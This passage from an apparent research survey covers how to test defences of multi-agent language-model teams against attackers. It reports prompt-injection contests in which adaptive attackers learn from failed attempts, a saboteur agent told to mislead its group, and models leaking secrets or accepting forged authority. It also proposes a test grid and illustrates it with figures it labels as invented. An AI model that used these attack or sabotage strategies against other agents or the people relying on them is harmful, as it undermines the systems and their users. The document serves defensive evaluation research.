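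Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) write in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* that researchers would need to specify how often new adversaries join, how varied they are, and how the reward accounts for their number and type. An agent would also need to distinguish an adversary from an unskilled partner.

Work on language models has begun to fill this gap. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether models can adapt to unknown partners, but those partners are not hostile. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a teammate who pushes the agent to cheat.

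*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave one team member the worst possible answer to a survival exercise and told it to sabotage the group. The teams performed only slightly worse, perhaps because their tendency to compromise diluted the bad answer, just as it diluted experts' advice. A saboteur that watched the discussion and proposed something close to the group's average might have influence that is harder to dilute.

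### How much a single turn misses

How researchers test a defence can matter as much as how they train it. Jain and colleagues built 21 scenarios in which one model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting support replies, while an attacking model controls part of what the first model reads. The attacker sees each response and may try up to 15 times, while the defender starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers ran 945 contests among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model tested as both attacker and defender.

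On the first attempt, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 attempts, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt.

Repetition alone could produce an increase of this size. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios in which some attackers could not see their earlier attempts or the responses. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36. In those scenarios, learning from failure evidently accounted for most of the increase.

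Successful attacks that were recorded and replayed unchanged worked 67% of the time against the model they were recorded on and 12% of the time against the other two. Replacing the model behind the software team's reviewer would therefore stop most attacks prepared for the old one. But a benchmark made of old recordings would make the new reviewer look safer than it is against an attacker who can search for new attacks.

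Replacing one model with another can also introduce a new weakness. In repeat tests with 60 contests per model, Opus gave away a secret from an earlier session in 50% of contests, GPT-5.4 in 10% and Gemini in 5%. Gemini accepted a paper on the basis of forged authority in 43% of contests, GPT-5.4 in 2% and Opus in none. An attacker that noticed the replacement could switch to a goal that the new model is more vulnerable to.

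The benchmark tests one agent at a time, without tools, so it provides little evidence about teams. Most of its individual comparisons rest on five contests. The results also depend on what counts as success. A broader rule, under which forbidden text anywhere in the output counted, raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152.

### Crossing two kinds of attacker with two kinds of team

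Jain and colleagues compare several attacking and defending models, but keep the same defending model throughout each contest. Researchers need to vary both the attacker and the team to learn whether attackers can exploit changes in a team. With two kinds of attacker and two kinds of team, there are four combinations to test.

- With a fixed attacker and a fixed team, the test measures whether the defence stops known attacks under the conditions it was built for.
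- With a fixed attacker and a changing team, it measures how far the changes alone upset the defence.
- With an adaptive attacker and a fixed team, it measures whether the attacker can learn a way around the defence.
- With an adaptive attacker and a changing team, it measures whether the attacker can turn the changes to its advantage.

Each cell also needs a run with no defence. The figures below are invented to show why.

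| Attacker | Team | Success with no defence | Success with the defence | Reduction in points | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 40% | 10% | 30 | 75% |
| Fixed | Changing | 30% | 12% | 18 | 60% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 60% | 25% | 35 | 58% |
| Adaptive | Changing | 65% | 50% | 15 | 23% |

With a fixed attacker, changing the team weakens the defence more than the defended runs suggest. The success rate in those runs rises only from 10% to 12%, but the changes also broke some of the attacks, which would have succeeded only 30% of the time with no defence. The defence therefore lowers the success rate by 18 points, down from 30 before the changes. When attacks get stronger during a test, as they did in the test of OpenEvoShield, the defended runs can instead make changing the team seem to matter more than it does.

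Against the adaptive attacker, the defence loses 20 points when the team changes, falling from 35 to 15. This is 8 points more than the loss of 12, and the attacker gains those 8 points by responding to the changes. If researchers found no such difference in real tests, the changes would still be a problem for the defence, but the attacker would not be exploiting them.

The adaptive attacker should be able to adapt to the undefended team as well as the defended one. *AgentSys* tests its rewriting attack on the defended agent but uses only the standard attack on an undefended one. Rewriting would probably have worked better on the undefended agent too, so the comparison may understate how much the defence helps.

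### Where existing studies fit

In the next table, a changing team is one whose members, connections or normal behaviour change during the test.

| | Fixed team or single agent | Changing team |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | *SAIGuard*, G-Safeguard, Pan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* | OpenEvoShield |
| Adaptive attacker | ATLAS, Yan and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, *AgentSys*, *The Attacker Moves Second* | Sen and Freedman (simulated networks); possibly *Evo-Attacker* (2026) |

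*SAIGuard* uses the same number of agents, share of attackers, tasks and topology for every defence it compares. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show what happens when one of these changes during a run. Comparing several topologies doesn't show this either, because each run has only one.

Such comparisons are still useful preparation. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the easiest topology to attack depended on the model, with a star, a chain and a more general one-way graph each being the easiest for at least one model. Optimising the attack narrowed these differences. A fixed attack could therefore do better or worse in a changing team because of the topologies the team passed through, so researchers should also test each of those topologies as a fixed team.

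In distributed computing, Sen and Freedman's study belongs in the fourth cell because their simulated attacker watched the groups to choose which member should rejoin. For language models, the nearest candidate is *Evo-Attacker*. It trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and describes the team as a dynamic graph, but it belongs in this cell only if members or links actually change during its attacks. No other language-model study in the table belongs there, although relevant experiments could exist under other names.

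Researchers can build a changing team for such a test. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) restructures teams of language models while they work, using simulated tools that sometimes fail. These failures are random, so researchers would have to replace them with failures timed by an attacker.

### What a test result should specify

A success rate from any of the four cells means little without the conditions that produced it. For the software team, those conditions might be as follows.

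| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | 100 attempts, with at most one compromised agent at a time |
| Attacker's knowledge | It reads the web reader's messages but not the detector's scores |
| Reaction time | It needs three jobs to adjust to a change |
| Rate of team change | One member or link changes every ten jobs |
| False positive rate | Separate rates for newcomers and established agents |
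| Cost to useful work | Jobs completed, tokens used and delay, with no attack |

Reporting results for several attack budgets helps show how vulnerable a design is. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) studied an attack on a program that decides which agent gets a task, and varied the length of the attacker's added text from 1 to 16 tokens. Against one existing design, the success rate was 64% with no added text, about 70% with one token and more than 86% with three, then levelled off. Testing with only one token would have made the design look safer than it was.

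Reaction time and the rate of change matter mainly in relation to each other. Suppose the adaptive attacker succeeds 50% of the time when its plan is up to date and 12% when it is not. If it needs three jobs to adjust and the team changes every ten, its average is

(3 × 12% + 7 × 50%) / 10 = 38.6%.

If the team changes every four jobs, the average falls to 21.5%, and if it changes every three, the attacker never catches up. The same defence could therefore look weak in one test and strong in another purely because the team changes more often in the second.

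The false positive rate needs to be split between established agents and newcomers, as in the table, because newcomers may be few. If a detector flags 2% of established agents and 30% of newcomers, and newcomers make up 5% of the team, the overall rate is only 3.4%. The company would think the detector was working well while the detector kept silencing the specialists the planner had just recruited.

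To measure how much a defence hinders useful work, researchers could copy the design of *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Each task in that paper runs once with the agent alone, once in a team where nothing goes wrong, and three times in the actual test. A task counts only if the model can solve it alone, so a lack of skill isn't mistaken for poor teamwork. In a security test, the trouble-free team should change as often as the team under attack. Otherwise, researchers might blame the defence for delays caused by the changes.

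The full test also needs many runs. Testing four cells with and without a defence takes eight sets of runs. With 60 runs in each set, the margin of error on the 8-point difference in the invented example would be about 32 points. Reducing that margin to 8 points would take about 970 runs per set, or nearly 7,800 in total. Using the same jobs in all eight sets would probably lower that number, because differences in difficulty between jobs would largely cancel out.
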